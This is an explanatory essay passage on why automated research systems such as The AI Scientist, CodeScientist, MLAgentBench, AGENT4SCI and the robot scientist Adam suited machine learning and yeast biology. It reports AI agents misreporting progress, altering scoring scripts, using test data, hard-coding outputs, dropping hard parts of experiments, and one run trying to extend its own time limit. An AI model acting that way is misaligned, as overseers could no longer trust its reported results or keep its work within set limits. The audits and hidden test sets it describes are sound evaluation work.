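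Parallel testing does not help with questions that only come up once the results are in. GPT-5 chose all the mixtures in a round before seeing any of that round's results. If a result suggested that an ingredient was missing, GPT-5 could not test it until a later round. A machine learning agent can edit its program to test a new idea and get the result the same afternoon.

The AI Scientist made surprisingly little use of fast feedback. It could have run more than 1,500 rounds, but the 2024 version stopped after five training runs per idea. GPT-5 went through six rounds on a single problem. Fast feedback mainly let The AI Scientist try many separate ideas and discard the failures without having to pursue any of them for long.

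### What larger training runs cost

The speed and low cost depended on the size of the experiments. Lu and colleagues chose tiny models and datasets to save computing power, and they expected the balance of costs to change with larger experiments. They say they could afford too few runs for the system to control for network size, which often led to "deceptive or inaccurate conclusions". An improvement in drawing a two-dimensional dinosaur may also disappear in a real image generator, and testing that takes a much bigger experiment.

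The largest experiments use processors on a completely different scale. According to SemiAnalysis, AI companies sign four- and five-year contracts for clusters equivalent to roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 processors, and some are larger. The companies also use such clusters to serve customers, so a contract is not the price of an experiment. But suppose that one training run occupies the smaller cluster for 30 days:

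24,000 processors × 24 hours × 30 days = 17.28 million processor-hours

That is nine million times what The AI Scientist used per idea. At the H100 price of $2.74 an hour, the run costs about $47 million. This estimate is probably too low, because newer processors tend to cost more. In early 2026, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for short-term use of the B200, another recent Nvidia processor.

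If each run takes 30 days to give feedback, six such runs fit in six months, as many rounds as GPT-5 had in the laboratory. Each run would cost more than a thousand times as much as a laboratory round, even with the laboratory round priced at Ginkgo's rate for small orders.

Researchers may also have to wait for processors. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or the similar H200s in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had sold out. The AI Scientist, however, needed only eight such processors for half a day.

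## Why did it help that the experiment was a computer program?

Fast and cheap experiments only help a system that can carry them out. A language model produces text, and in machine learning that text can be the experiment itself, because a training run is a program that an ordinary computer can run once the model has written it. In most sciences, text can only describe an experiment. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls AI research "inherently digital" and contrasts it with disciplines that depend on physical work.

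### From a written plan to a result

To turn a written laboratory plan into a physical result, someone has to obtain the materials, work out the volumes, dispense the liquids, wait for the reaction and measure what it produced. Robots can do part of this, but only after people have set them up for that kind of experiment. Mistakes can go unnoticed until the plate is finished, as GPT-5's unit error did at Ginkgo. Even when the plan has no such error, either a poor recipe or a badly dispensed ingredient could cause a dim well.

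A program that crashes usually leaves a more exact record of what went wrong than a failed physical experiment does. Suppose a language model edits a network so that one layer outputs four numbers but the next accepts only two. The program stops, and the error message gives the line of code and the two mismatched sizes. The model can use this message to correct the code, as Aider did in The AI Scientist. Because the error message and the repair are both text, the model doesn't need a measuring instrument to detect the problem or a robot to fix it.

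A program's files can also be copied and restored to an earlier state, unlike a plate of cells that has been used in an experiment. *ScienceFlow* (2026), by a team at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, describes an agent that relies heavily on this. Whenever the agent gets a measurable result, the software saves the whole working folder, including the code, the trained models and the test results. Later the agent can continue from where it is or restore any saved folder, and from there either extend the old approach or try a different one. The team saves whole folders because a written summary of earlier work is not enough to rebuild a running experiment. Restoring a folder does not recover the computing time already used.

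Public code lets an agent start from a working method and improve it instead of writing everything from scratch. Kon and colleagues could draw 461 experiments from 51 papers at two 2024 conferences because the papers had public code. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) built the eight research tasks in *FML-bench* on well-known public projects, each with a standard method that trains within two hours. The projects used different file names, settings and training stages, so the team supplied the exact commands for running each one.

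ScienceFlow also works on mathematical optimisation and scientific modelling, which share most of these advantages.

### MLAgentBench, a precursor from 2023

Ten months before The AI Scientist, *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues at Stanford, 2023) introduced MLAgentBench, a set of 15 tasks that tested how well language models could run machine learning experiments. Lu and colleagues later listed it among the work closest to their own. The agents received a goal, some data and usually a starter program, and most of the tasks were to build a more accurate model. They did not choose a research question or write a paper.

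Huang and colleagues chose machine learning for much the same reasons as the developers of The AI Scientist. They point out that research agents are hard to evaluate when experiments are slow, expensive and difficult to score, but that in machine learning the experiment cycle is "relatively short and digital with clear objective metrics".

Some tasks used datasets that researchers had studied for years, such as CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Others came from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, and were only two to ten months old. The hardest included BabyLM, a research challenge in which a model learns language from about 10 million words. Other tasks were to speed up code or build a research tool, such as a program that generates bibliographies.

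At each step, the language model received the task, a list of possible actions and a history of its work. It replied with an updated plan, a note of which facts it had confirmed, and one action, such as reading a file, editing it, undoing an edit or running a script. The software carried out the action and returned the output as text. It also saved a copy of all the files after every action, so the researchers could see where a run had gone wrong.

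The only kind of experiment Huang and colleagues' agents could run was a Python script, which was enough for work on photographs, film reviews, citation networks and medical records. Huang and colleagues mention in a footnote that a biology agent would need a more specialised action, "running a biology experiment". That would add only one item to the list of actions, but carrying it out would require a laboratory.

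In one CIFAR-10 run, the starter program classified 52.5% of the test photographs correctly after five passes through the training data. An agent based on Anthropic's first Claude model tripled the learning rate, which made accuracy much worse. It then tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and got 49.3%. Next it gave the network more filters, the components that detect patterns in an image, and reached 64.3%. The agent kept each version in its own file, so failed changes didn't affect later attempts.

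Huang and colleagues counted a run as a success if it beat the starter program by more than 10%. Their GPT-4 agent succeeded almost 90% of the time at sorting papers in a citation network by subject. It succeeded between 0 and 30% of the time on the recent Kaggle competitions, and never on BabyLM. The models' training data probably included a lot about the older datasets, which would explain part of the gap.

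Error messages only helped if the model could use them. On CIFAR-10, the Claude agent got stuck trying to fix its own code in 40% of runs, mostly over mismatched sizes, wrong variable names and indentation. In another 20% it made up its progress. One run reported 26.35% accuracy as an improvement, even though the starter program's 51.80% was listed just above. GPT-4 largely avoided both problems and failed more often because of bad plans. Programs therefore suited language models as experiments only once the models were good enough at repairing code, which helps explain why end-to-end systems did not appear until 2024.

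The final version of *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best agent, which used Claude 3 Opus, had an average success rate of 37.5% across 13 tasks.

Agents have since become far better at this sort of engineering. *MLE-bench*, a larger test from 2024, compares agents with the original human entrants in 75 Kaggle competitions. The best agent in 2024 did well enough for a medal in 16.9% of them. In a contest with at least 1,000 teams, a medal requires finishing in the top 10%. In August 2026, *ScienceFlow* reported medals in 70.2% of the competitions with a limit of 24 hours for each. *Pro² Agent* reported 76.0% in November 2026 with a limit of 48 hours, and its agent beat the median human entry in 84.0%. Current models may have seen solutions to some of these competitions in training, so the scores could overstate how well they would do on new problems.

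### CodeScientist and its 250 runs

Unlike the agents in MLAgentBench, which were given their goals, CodeScientist, a 2025 system from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, also proposed its own experiments. These were about language model agents that act in virtual environments, such as text-based games about cooking or science. Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) found in *CodeScientist* that nearly all the ideas from an early version were too complex or too vague for the software to build. Many required downloading and modifying whatever models the scientific literature mentioned.

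They solved this by tying the ideas to code that already worked. People supplied 57 recent papers and ten codeblocks, which are short programs for common jobs such as calling a language model, loading a game, drawing a plot or comparing two results statistically. The software sent a model two random papers and summaries of the codeblocks, and asked it for new ideas that combined the papers' ideas, extended them or challenged their assumptions. This made the ideas easier to carry out, but it also steered the research towards questions that could be answered with the available code.

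CodeScientist produced about 2,000 ideas. A specialist picked 50 that looked feasible and different from one another, and added brief comments to each. The system then made five separate attempts at every idea, or 250 runs. In each run, a model wrote a program using the relevant codeblocks, and the software ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records all output and limits spending. The model read the output and decided whether the experiment was complete and faithful to the plan. If not, it revised the program and the cycle started again. Each run began with a small pilot version, so most repairs were quick and cheap, and moved on to the full experiment when the pilot worked.

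Each run was limited to 25 of these cycles, $10 and six hours. The average run took 15.8 cycles and 131 minutes, cost $4.23, and produced a 506-line program. Only 41% of runs finished successfully. Most of the others ran out of repair cycles or time, and in 9% the code was too long for the model to write out.

The repeated attempts made up for many of these failures. If every run had the same 41% chance and failures were independent, the chance of at least one finished run in five would be

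1 − (1 − 0.41)⁵ ≈ 0.93

In practice some ideas are much harder than others, so the true figure is probably lower. The repeats were also useful because the same plan often led to quite different programs, and the system compared their results to see whether they agreed.

CodeScientist flagged 19 ideas as possible discoveries. Three outside researchers read the papers it had written about them, and a majority judged 13 to be at least minimally sound and new. One of the system's developers then read the code and logs for all 19 and tried to replicate the results with more data. Six of the 13 also passed this check. The 250 runs cost $4.23 each, for a total of about $1,060, or $176 for each of the six results, not counting people's time.

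In one of the six, a language model's confidence in its predictions about a virtual environment had little to do with whether they were correct. In another, a language model was bad at choosing resistors that add up to a target value. In a third, an agent that kept notes in the form of a graph did better in a complex simulated world than one without them. Jansen and colleagues describe all six as incremental.

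People contributed a good deal to this result. When the team let the system choose and run 100 ideas by itself, only two led to candidate discoveries that passed the internal review.

### Code that runs but does not test the idea

An error message appears when the computer cannot carry out an instruction. If the instructions are valid but implement the wrong experiment, the program runs to the end and produces normal-looking numbers.

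This happened with one of the seven results that the outside reviewers accepted but the code review rejected. According to the paper, an agent that built a graph of its surroundings and checked it for mistakes did better than an agent that skipped the check. Two of the three reviewers considered the experiment sound. But in the code, neither agent ever used its graph, and both picked actions at random. The unused upscaling in The AI Scientist's dual-scale paper was the same kind of fault.

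Such faults are hard to find because most of the program does what the paper describes. Jansen and colleagues write that the error may be a single line in a long file. They also found that programs sometimes carried out a much simpler procedure than the one planned. The repair cycle may encourage this, since deleting the difficult part of an experiment is one way to stop the program from crashing.

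Kon and colleagues measured how often code that runs also implements the intended experiment. They gave agents a research question from a published paper, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. The agents had to design the experiment, program it, run it and draw a conclusion. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 33.2% of the programs ran properly, but only 14.9% also implemented the experiment correctly. No agent got more than 0.5% of the experiments completely right, from design to conclusion. Agents have improved a great deal since these tests in 2025, but a program can still run without errors and test the wrong thing.

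Programs can also alter the conditions set for them, as when a run of The AI Scientist tried to extend its own time limit.

The code at least lets others find these faults. Jansen and colleagues could read every instruction behind a result and run the same program again on more data. They rejected three other results this way, all of which the outside reviewers had unanimously accepted. In each, a new kind of agent had seemed to do better than a standard one, but the advantage disappeared with more data. A reviewer of a laboratory study can read the protocol, but would need the materials and equipment to repeat the experiment.

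## Could the results be scored automatically, and did the scores measure good science?

The AI Scientist had to choose its next step without waiting for a person to read its code and find faulty experiments. It used automatic metrics for single experiments and the Automated Reviewer's scores for whole papers. Machine learning suited both kinds of score because its experiments routinely produce metrics and the field publishes many of its peer reviews. But unsound research can still produce good metrics and get good reviews.

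### What each score decided

Within a project, Aider used the metrics from one run to plan the next. For a language model, the usual metric is validation loss, the logarithm of the perplexity on held-out text.

In the version without a template, a language model also chose the metrics, right after the system settled on an idea. According to the supplement by Yamada and colleagues, the search moved on from tuning once the code beat a baseline on those metrics, but according to their main text, it moved on once training was stable on at least two datasets. If the supplement is right, the software set the target and also checked whether the code had reached it.

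The developers meant the reviewer's scores to guide the choice between projects, but in the reported runs they used the scores to compare language models and computing budgets instead. Lu and colleagues put the cost of a review at 25 to 50 cents, so they could afford to score every paper.

### Good numbers from bad experiments

The leaks of later text on the language template show how a good metric can mislead. Suppose a model gives the correct next character a probability of 1/4. Its loss on that character is log 4, or about 1.39. If a change to the code puts that character in the model's input, the model can copy it, so the probability rises to almost 1 and the loss falls to almost 0. The program has calculated the loss correctly, but the improvement is worthless because a model writing new text has no later characters to copy. Yamada and colleagues call this a common failure on the language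 template.

Chance can also produce a good score. Suppose The AI Scientist makes five changes that do nothing, so their results differ from the original program's only through random variation. The original then has a one in six chance of scoring best, and five times out of six at least one useless change looks like an improvement. The dual-scale paper reported every run, so its readers could at least see how many attempts the best result was chosen from.

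*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tests how easily a language model can detect four such problems: data leakage, picking the best result after the fact, choosing an unsuitable benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) and reporting only flattering metrics. When the model read only the finished paper, as the Automated Reviewer did, it was right about 46% to 58% of the time, depending on the problem, which is close to guessing. When it could also read the logs and code, it was right 70% to 80% of the time.

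### Why machine learning could test its reviewer

A language model can grade a paper in any field, but to check its grades, the developers needed many papers with known outcomes. For machine learning, these were available on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions and their reviews. Yamada and colleagues write that ICLR is the only major machine learning conference that releases all its decisions, including rejections. Lu and colleagues tested their first reviewer on 500 papers from ICLR 2022. The later team used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, plus a set from 2025 that was too recent to be in the language model's training data.

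The field had also tested its human reviewers. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent a random 10% of submissions to two separate committees, without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the outcome for 882 papers. Authors withdrew 118 of them, which left 764 with two decisions each:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
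|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 462 |

The committees agreed on 561 papers, or 73%. That sounds respectable, but a second committee that rejected everything would have agreed with the first on 558 papers, which is also 73%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving accepted and rejected papers equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of accepted papers the reviewer accepts + share of rejected papers the reviewer rejects)

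Rejecting everything now scores only 50%. If the first committee's decisions count as correct, the second committee's balanced accuracy is

½ × (99/206 + 462/558) = ½ × (0.48 + 0.83) ≈ 0.65

Yamada and colleagues give this figure as 66%.

### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

The 2024 reviewer ran on GPT-4o, and the newer one runs on o4-mini, another OpenAI model.

| Reviewer | Test papers | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected | Balanced accuracy |
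|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2024 | ICLR 2022 | 31% | 39% | 65% |
| Automated Reviewer, newer | ICLR 2017–2024 | 45% | 17% | 69% |
| Automated Reviewer, newer | ICLR 2025 | 52% | 17% | 66% |

On the 2025 papers, the software had the same balanced accuracy as the human committee but made the opposite errors. The committee rejected 52% of the papers that its counterpart had accepted and accepted 17% of those that its counterpart had rejected. The software accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of those that the conference had accepted. The average error rate is 34.5% in both cases.

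The difference matters when most papers are weak. If a system wrote 1,000 papers, of which 100 deserved acceptance, a reviewer with the software's error rates would pass 83 of the good papers and 468 of the others, so only 15% of the papers it passed would be good. A reviewer with the human committee's error rates would pass 48 good papers and 153 others, so 24% would be good. A system that built on the papers the Automated Reviewer accepted would therefore use more of its good ideas than one that relied on the human committee, but also three times as many bad ones.

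The reviewer's leniency depends partly on its prompt. When the team told it to reject papers if it was unsure, it accepted only 18% of the papers that had originally been rejected, but it turned down 41% of those that had been accepted. Yamada and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement overall and kept the original prompt. For the imaginary system above, however, the stricter prompt would be better, passing 59 good papers and 162 others.

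All these rates come from human-written papers. The newer reviewer was much stricter with The AI Scientist's papers and rejected all three workshop submissions until the team adjusted the prompt to workshop standards. Yamada and colleagues did not measure its error rates on AI-written papers, so it may not be lenient toward them.

The comparison with people is also rough. The human and software figures come from different conferences. In the ICLR data, the accepted papers were final versions, which their authors could have improved after review, while the rejected ones were original submissions. Lu and colleagues found that their software reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score, while the scores of two human reviewers had a correlation of 0.14 with each other. This does not show that the software was the better reviewer, because an average is less noisy than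 one person's score and therefore easier to match.

Human reviewers' decisions are also an unreliable measure of quality. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its review again. They take this as evidence that the merit of research is hard to measure objectively. Software that predicted these decisions perfectly would reproduce the arbitrary ones too.

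### An independent test

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) describes a test of the 2024 system by three researchers with no connection to Sakana AI. They chose the subject, which was improving the energy efficiency of recommender systems, programs that predict things such as how a user would rate a film. A third-year computer science student wrote the template, which trained a simple recommender on a standard collection of film ratings and measured its error. GPT-4o generated ten ideas, and the team supplied two more.

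The system labeled all twelve ideas as novel, although one was micro-batching, a well-known way to train on small groups of examples. Five of the twelve experiments (42%) failed because of coding errors. The other seven became papers, which cited a median of five works, and one of the papers contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here".

The first version of *An Evaluation of Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025) reports that four of the seven papers contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment was supposed to compare four settings of a method for testing models with less computation, but the code used the same setting throughout. The system also failed to rerun the original method for comparison. Its paper then reported better performance, which the method cannot provide because it is designed only to save energy.

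Another paper's goal was to improve energy efficiency, but it reported a lower prediction error, which doesn't measure efficiency, as a success. Training time had fallen only from 116 to 115 seconds and memory use had risen, so the experiment had done almost nothing to meet the goal.

Beel and colleagues also tested the Automated Reviewer. It rejected all seven papers and made some valid criticisms, such as the use of a single small dataset, but it overlooked missing sections and flawed results. It also rejected nine of ten papers written by people, which seems to contradict the leniency described above. Beel and colleagues probably got this result because they used the reviewer's direct verdict. Lu and colleagues had found that GPT-4o rejected 76% of accepted papers in its direct verdicts. They got more balanced results by ignoring the verdict and accepting any paper with a score of at least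 6.

The study was small, with one dataset, one template and twelve ideas, and GPT-4o had produced weaker papers than Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the developers' own tests. The seven papers cost only $42 in total and took about 25 hours of human work, or three and a half hours each. Beel and colleagues estimated that a student would need 20 to 40 hours for a similar paper. They considered the system a milestone despite its faults, and compared its papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline.

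### The developers' improvements

The later version of The AI Scientist addresses several of these faults by using tree search, repeating runs and searching the literature while it generates ideas. Yamada and colleagues also report that papers got better as language models improved and as the system ran more experiments per paper.

The Automated Reviewer provided the evidence for both trends. Newer models may do better research, but they probably also write more convincing papers, and a reviewer that never opens the code can't easily distinguish better research from more convincing writing. Yamada and colleagues advise against taking the papers' scientific content at face value and recommend treating the papers as hints for people to follow up.

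*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026), a second outside test, had people check the papers that automated reviewers had accepted. It gave six systems, including both versions of The AI Scientist, specifications based on eight outstanding papers from ICML 2025, another leading machine learning conference. The 48 attempts produced 37 papers long enough to review. Three automated reviewers from other developers assessed them, and 10 were accepted, none of them written by the later version of The AI Scientist.

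Each of the ten papers then went to three human reviewers, who reported invented or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. Their overall ratings correlated only weakly with the automated ones (0.29). The correlations were much higher for soundness (0.77) and the importance of the contribution (0.84), though ten papers are too few to estimate any of these precisely.

The human reviewers in this test knew that the papers came from AI, which may have made them stricter. Nobody checked whether the automated reviewers had rejected any good papers. The later AI Scientist also ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, which were weaker than the models its developers had used.

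Developers still rely on this kind of scoring. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) compares a newer system, SAGE, with the later AI Scientist on twelve topics. A single language model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each submission without knowing which system had produced it. SAGE averaged 52.0 and The AI Scientist 48.2. A missing paper counted as zero, so the scores partly reflect how often each system finished. SAGE checks the numbers in its tables against the experiments, but it does not check whether the text describes the method the code used.

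### How many scientific problems come with a usable score?

Outside machine learning research, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, looked for scientific problems that agents could work on by hill-climbing, which means changing a program repeatedly and keeping the changes that improve its score. They built a test called AGENT4SCI in which agents try to improve the best published machine learning model for a scientific task, such as finding dead trees in aerial photographs. To be included, a task had to meet seven criteria:

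1. It has a held-out test set, or data that the team can divide to make one.
2. The data fit within 512 gigabytes.
3. The published model trains within six hours on one Nvidia H200 processor.
4. The task involves training a model, not just asking questions of an existing one.
5. The best published result leaves room for improvement.
6. The validation data resemble the test data, so progress on one predicts progress on the other.
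7. The code and data are public, with a licence that allows researchers to share them.

The team describes its search in most detail for one source, the 2025 NeurIPS track for papers that introduce datasets and benchmarks.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 497 |
| Papers about a scientific or technical field, not AI itself | 207 |
| Papers that met all seven criteria according to Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 |
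| Papers that still met them after people had checked | 40 |
| Papers kept after a close look at the text and code | 10 |

Ten out of 497 is 2%, but that isn't the share of scientific problems with usable scores, because papers were also excluded for other reasons. The largest cut removed 290 papers with benchmarks about AI itself, many of which surely have automatic metrics. Of the 207 that remained, 40 met all seven criteria, or about one in five, and another 60 met six. A paper could have a good metric and still fail either of the two criteria that excluded the most papers, which were training time (only 43% met it) and similar validation and test data (53% met it).

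Of the 30 papers removed in the last cut, nine turned out to be about AI and another nine had tasks that were too narrow or peripheral. The team dropped others because their results could not be reproduced or their training code was missing, and a few to keep a balance between fields.

One in five is also not an estimate for science as a whole, because every paper in the track had already turned its subject into a dataset or benchmark for computers. The count excluded laboratory projects that had not done this. Even when a laboratory experiment yields a number, people can disagree about it, as they have about the size of a drug's effect in the case of a drug proposed by the biology system Robin.

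### Making the scores hard to cheat

Published metrics were often not ready for agents to use. In a pilot study, Zhong and colleagues gave agents 12 tasks with the original code and data. The agents gamed the evaluation on five of them. Some reported results on only a favourable part of the test set or used test data to choose a model. Others altered the scoring script or wrote the final outputs directly into the program. The team notes that this need not be deliberate, because many of the projects lacked fixed data splits or a clear definition of the metric.

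They responded by denying the agent access to the test data. The agent could use only training and validation data, a second agent scored its final model on the hidden test set, and a third checked the logs for signs of cheating. People also reproduced every published result before the tests began, and found that a benchmark for forecasting forest carbon had used the test set to choose its best model, a fault they had also seen in the agents. With a proper split, the error rose from 0.571 to 0.604.

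### How the agents performed

The finished test drew on other conferences and journals too, and had 20 benchmarks in 11 fields, from astronomy to neuroscience. Four agents each had eight H200 processors and 12 hours per run. Zhong and colleagues measured the relative improvement over the published model, which they had reproduced:

improvement = (new score − old score) ÷ |old score| × 100%

They reversed the sign when a lower score was better.

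| Agent | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.4% |

On every benchmark, at least one agent beat the published model, and the audits found no cheating. The best gain on each benchmark ranged from 1.1% for predicting the effects of protein mutations to 64.4% for calculating power flows in an electricity grid. The agents could therefore improve scientific models well outside AI research.

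A few large gains account for much of the averages. Without its two best benchmarks, Claude Opus's average falls to about 5.4%. Taking the best of four agents on each benchmark also favours lucky runs. Codex did worse than the published model on four of the 20 benchmarks. Zhong and colleagues warn that repeated runs of the same agent can give quite different results, and they do not treat the averages as a ranking. They had no human experts attempt the same tasks, so it is hard to say how difficult the improvements were.

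Most of the gains came from standard machine learning techniques, such as adjusting the learning rate, enlarging the model or replacing one type of network with another. On images of Mars, for example, Claude Opus raised the score for detecting cone-shaped landforms from 16.5 to 30.4 by switching to another existing detector. The agents rarely used knowledge of the scientific field, and they sometimes described routine techniques as creative ideas. The metric rises in the same way whether the improvement comes from better tuning or a new scientific insight.

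The team then gave two of the agents written instructions to read the scientific literature, try bolder ideas and question their own progress every hour. Claude Opus's average improvement rose to 20.1% and Codex's to 8.1%. On the electricity task, Claude Opus trained the model mainly to satisfy the physical laws of circuits instead of copying known solutions, and its improvement rose from 64.4% to 91.0%. The instructions may help less on other problems, because the team wrote them after studying how the agents failed on these benchmarks.

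## Did the choice of subject depend on who built the system?

A simpler explanation for why The AI Scientist worked on machine learning is that machine learning researchers built it, and people tend to automate the work they know. Other systems fit this pattern. Computer scientists working with yeast geneticists built Adam, which studied yeast genes, and chemists built Coscientist, which ran chemical reactions. Robin, which worked on biology, came from FutureHouse, a non-profit that exists to automate research in that field.

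Builders have practical reasons to stay in a field they know, since someone has to write the template or set up the robots and notice when a result is wrong. But every field contains thousands of problems, and these systems could not have solved most of them. Adam's builders explained their choice of problem unusually clearly.

### Why computer scientists studied yeast

Ross King, who led the project, thought of automating research in the late 1990s after taking a computer science post at the University of Wales, Aberystwyth, according to the Robohub interview *What I’ve learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026). He also had a first degree in microbiology and a doctorate on predicting protein structure with machine learning. For the first robot, he worked with Stephen Oliver, whom Times Higher Education described in 2004 as a professor of biological sciences at the University of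 Manchester.

The group's main motive was philosophical. King, Young and colleagues (2005) wrote in *The Robot Scientist Project* that people do not fully understand a phenomenon, in this case scientific discovery, until they can build a machine that reproduces it. Their practical motive was that biologists were producing data faster than anyone could analyse it.

The philosophical motive would have suited almost any science, but yeast had specific advantages. Biologists understood it better than any other organism with complex cells, yet about 30% of its roughly 6,000 genes still had no known function. Laboratories could obtain strains that each lacked one of those genes. Yeast also multiplies quickly and takes up little space. Sparkes and colleagues add that its growth is easy to measure and very sensitive to genetic changes.

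The group that built Adam also considered a faster subject than yeast. It was working with chemists at the University of Leeds on using very short laser pulses to control chemical reactions. A laser experiment took about one second and a yeast experiment took 24 hours, so the laser work gave feedback about 86,400 times faster. But the group already had a model of yeast metabolism and a partnership with yeast geneticists, which probably mattered more than speed when it chose yeast for Adam.

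### The first robot, 2004

Adam had a less automated predecessor, which the group described in *Nature* in 2004. Its task was to work out what certain yeast genes do. Most of these genes carry the instructions for an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction. Yeast uses a chain of such reactions to make the three aromatic amino acids, which it needs to build proteins. If a gene is missing, the chain may break, and the yeast then stops growing unless it gets a substance that the chain normally makes after the break.

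The team wrote this chain as a logical model in Prolog, a programming language for facts and rules. The model is a network in which substances are points and enzymes are the arrows between them. It predicts that a strain will grow if and only if a path leads from the nutrients to all three amino acids.

In an example from University of Wisconsin–Madison teaching slides, a yeast strain that lacks the gene YPR060C does not grow on the basic medium, even with added chorismate or phenylpyruvate, but it does grow with added prephenate. The missing enzyme must therefore turn chorismate into prephenate. Chorismate doesn't help because it comes before the missing step, and phenylpyruvate doesn't help because it leads to only one of the two amino acids that the strain can no longer make.

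The robot's software used deduction to work out what each hypothesis predicted, such as "without this gene, the strain will not grow on this medium". It used abduction to work backwards from a result to a possible cause. If a strain failed to grow, for example, the software could propose that it could not make tryptophan. Abduction produces guesses, because a break elsewhere in the chain could have the same effect, so the robot had to test them.

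### How the robot chose experiments

The supplements varied enormously in price. The most expensive cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest, according to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*. The software therefore estimated the total cost of reaching an answer if it ran a given experiment next:

expected cost ≈ C + c̄ × [p × J₊ + (1 − p) × J₋]

C is the price of the experiment, c̄ is the average price of the other experiments, and p is the probability that the yeast grows. J₊ measures the uncertainty that would remain if it grew, and J₋ the uncertainty if it did not:

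J = −Σ p(h) × ⌊log₂ p(h)⌋

Here p(h) is the probability of each remaining hypothesis, and the brackets mean rounding down. J is roughly the number of yes-or-no experiments still needed. It equals 2 for four equally likely hypotheses, 1 for two, and 0 when only one is left.

Suppose that four hypotheses are equally likely and that other experiments cost £10 on average. A £12 experiment that is certain to eliminate two hypotheses has an expected total cost of £12 + £10 × 1 = £22. A £5 experiment for which all four hypotheses predict the same result eliminates none, so its expected total cost is £5 + £10 × 2 = £25. The software would therefore choose the £12 experiment.

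The team tested this method on genes whose functions biologists already knew. To make the problem small enough to solve, they used only the eight of the pathway's 16 genes whose removal stopped growth on the basic medium. Nine of the pathway's 22 substances were available as supplements. Adding one or two at a time gave 45 possible experiments per gene, or 360 in all. Each round took 48 hours. The team stopped after five rounds, or ten days, because simulations showed that this would be enough for most of the genes.

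The abstract of *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that the robot's method of choosing experiments cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. King and colleagues write that the robot did as well as the best people who tried the task. Scientific American's *Robot Scientist As Effective As Humans At Lab Work* compares the robot with graduate students and quotes King calling the problems "relatively simple".

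People still moved the trays in and out of the incubators. The measurements of whether a strain grew also had about 25% noise, mostly because the robot was not in a sterile room and material spread between plates.

### How Adam formed its hypotheses

To discover something new, the robot needed to know most of what biologists already knew about yeast metabolism. The team expanded the model from about ten reactions to more than 1,000, but at that size, purely logical hypothesis generation was too slow. Adam instead compared yeast genes with those of other organisms, following steps that the team describes in the *Supporting Online Material* to its 2009 paper:

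1. Find "orphan" enzymes, which yeast appears to have but for which nobody has identified the gene.
2. Keep those whose loss should affect growth according to the model.
3. Look up genes for the same class of enzyme in other organisms.
4. Search the yeast genome for genes with similar sequences.
5. Propose that each match codes for the orphan enzyme.

The method relies on evolution, since similar genes in different species often come from a common ancestor and still do the same job.

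One of these enzymes helps yeast make the amino acid lysine. Biologists had studied it since the 1950s without settling which genes code for it. Adam's database listed only one gene for this class of enzyme, from the rat, and the search found three similar genes in yeast. Adam proposed all three. More than one could be right, because yeast can have several genes for the same job. Such genes are hard to find because if one is missing, another can partly make up for it, and the yeast grows almost normally.

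### The growth experiments

Adam therefore had to detect small differences in growth, whereas its predecessor only had to decide whether a strain grew at all. For each hypothesis, it selected available substances that were within two reactions of the orphan enzyme in the model. It then grew the strain without the gene and a normal strain, each with and without the substance. In simplified form, it measured:

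effect = (mutant with substance − mutant without) − (normal with substance − normal without)

If the hypothesis is right, the substance should affect the two strains differently, so the effect should not be zero. Subtracting the normal strain's response matters because extra nutrients can change the growth of any yeast.

A plate had 96 wells, enough for 24 copies of each of the four combinations. Averaging 24 copies reduces random noise to about a fifth, whereas the four copies in the GPT-5 project reduced it only to half. Adam also spread the copies across the plate in a balanced pattern so that a warmer corner, for example, would not favour one strain.

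*Robot Scientist* (King and Benway, 2006) describes a robot that took strains from a freezer of about 6,000, grew them and moved a measured quantity into the test mixtures. It then shone light through each well repeatedly to track growth, since a denser culture blocks more light. From the resulting growth curve, the software calculated values such as the growth rate and the delay before growth began, and used machine learning to judge whether the strains responded differently.

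Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day. Each took four or five days, much less than the month per round in the GPT-5 project, although Adam ran only one kind of experiment. Its discoveries were based on 26,495 growth curves and more than 6.6 million measurements.

### What the twelve confirmed hypotheses consist of

Of Adam's 20 hypotheses, 18 passed the usual statistical test, meaning that chance alone would produce such a clear difference less than 5% of the time. Five of the 18 already had good support in the literature, and Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. Another was probably wrong. The team counted the remaining 12 as new and confirmed.

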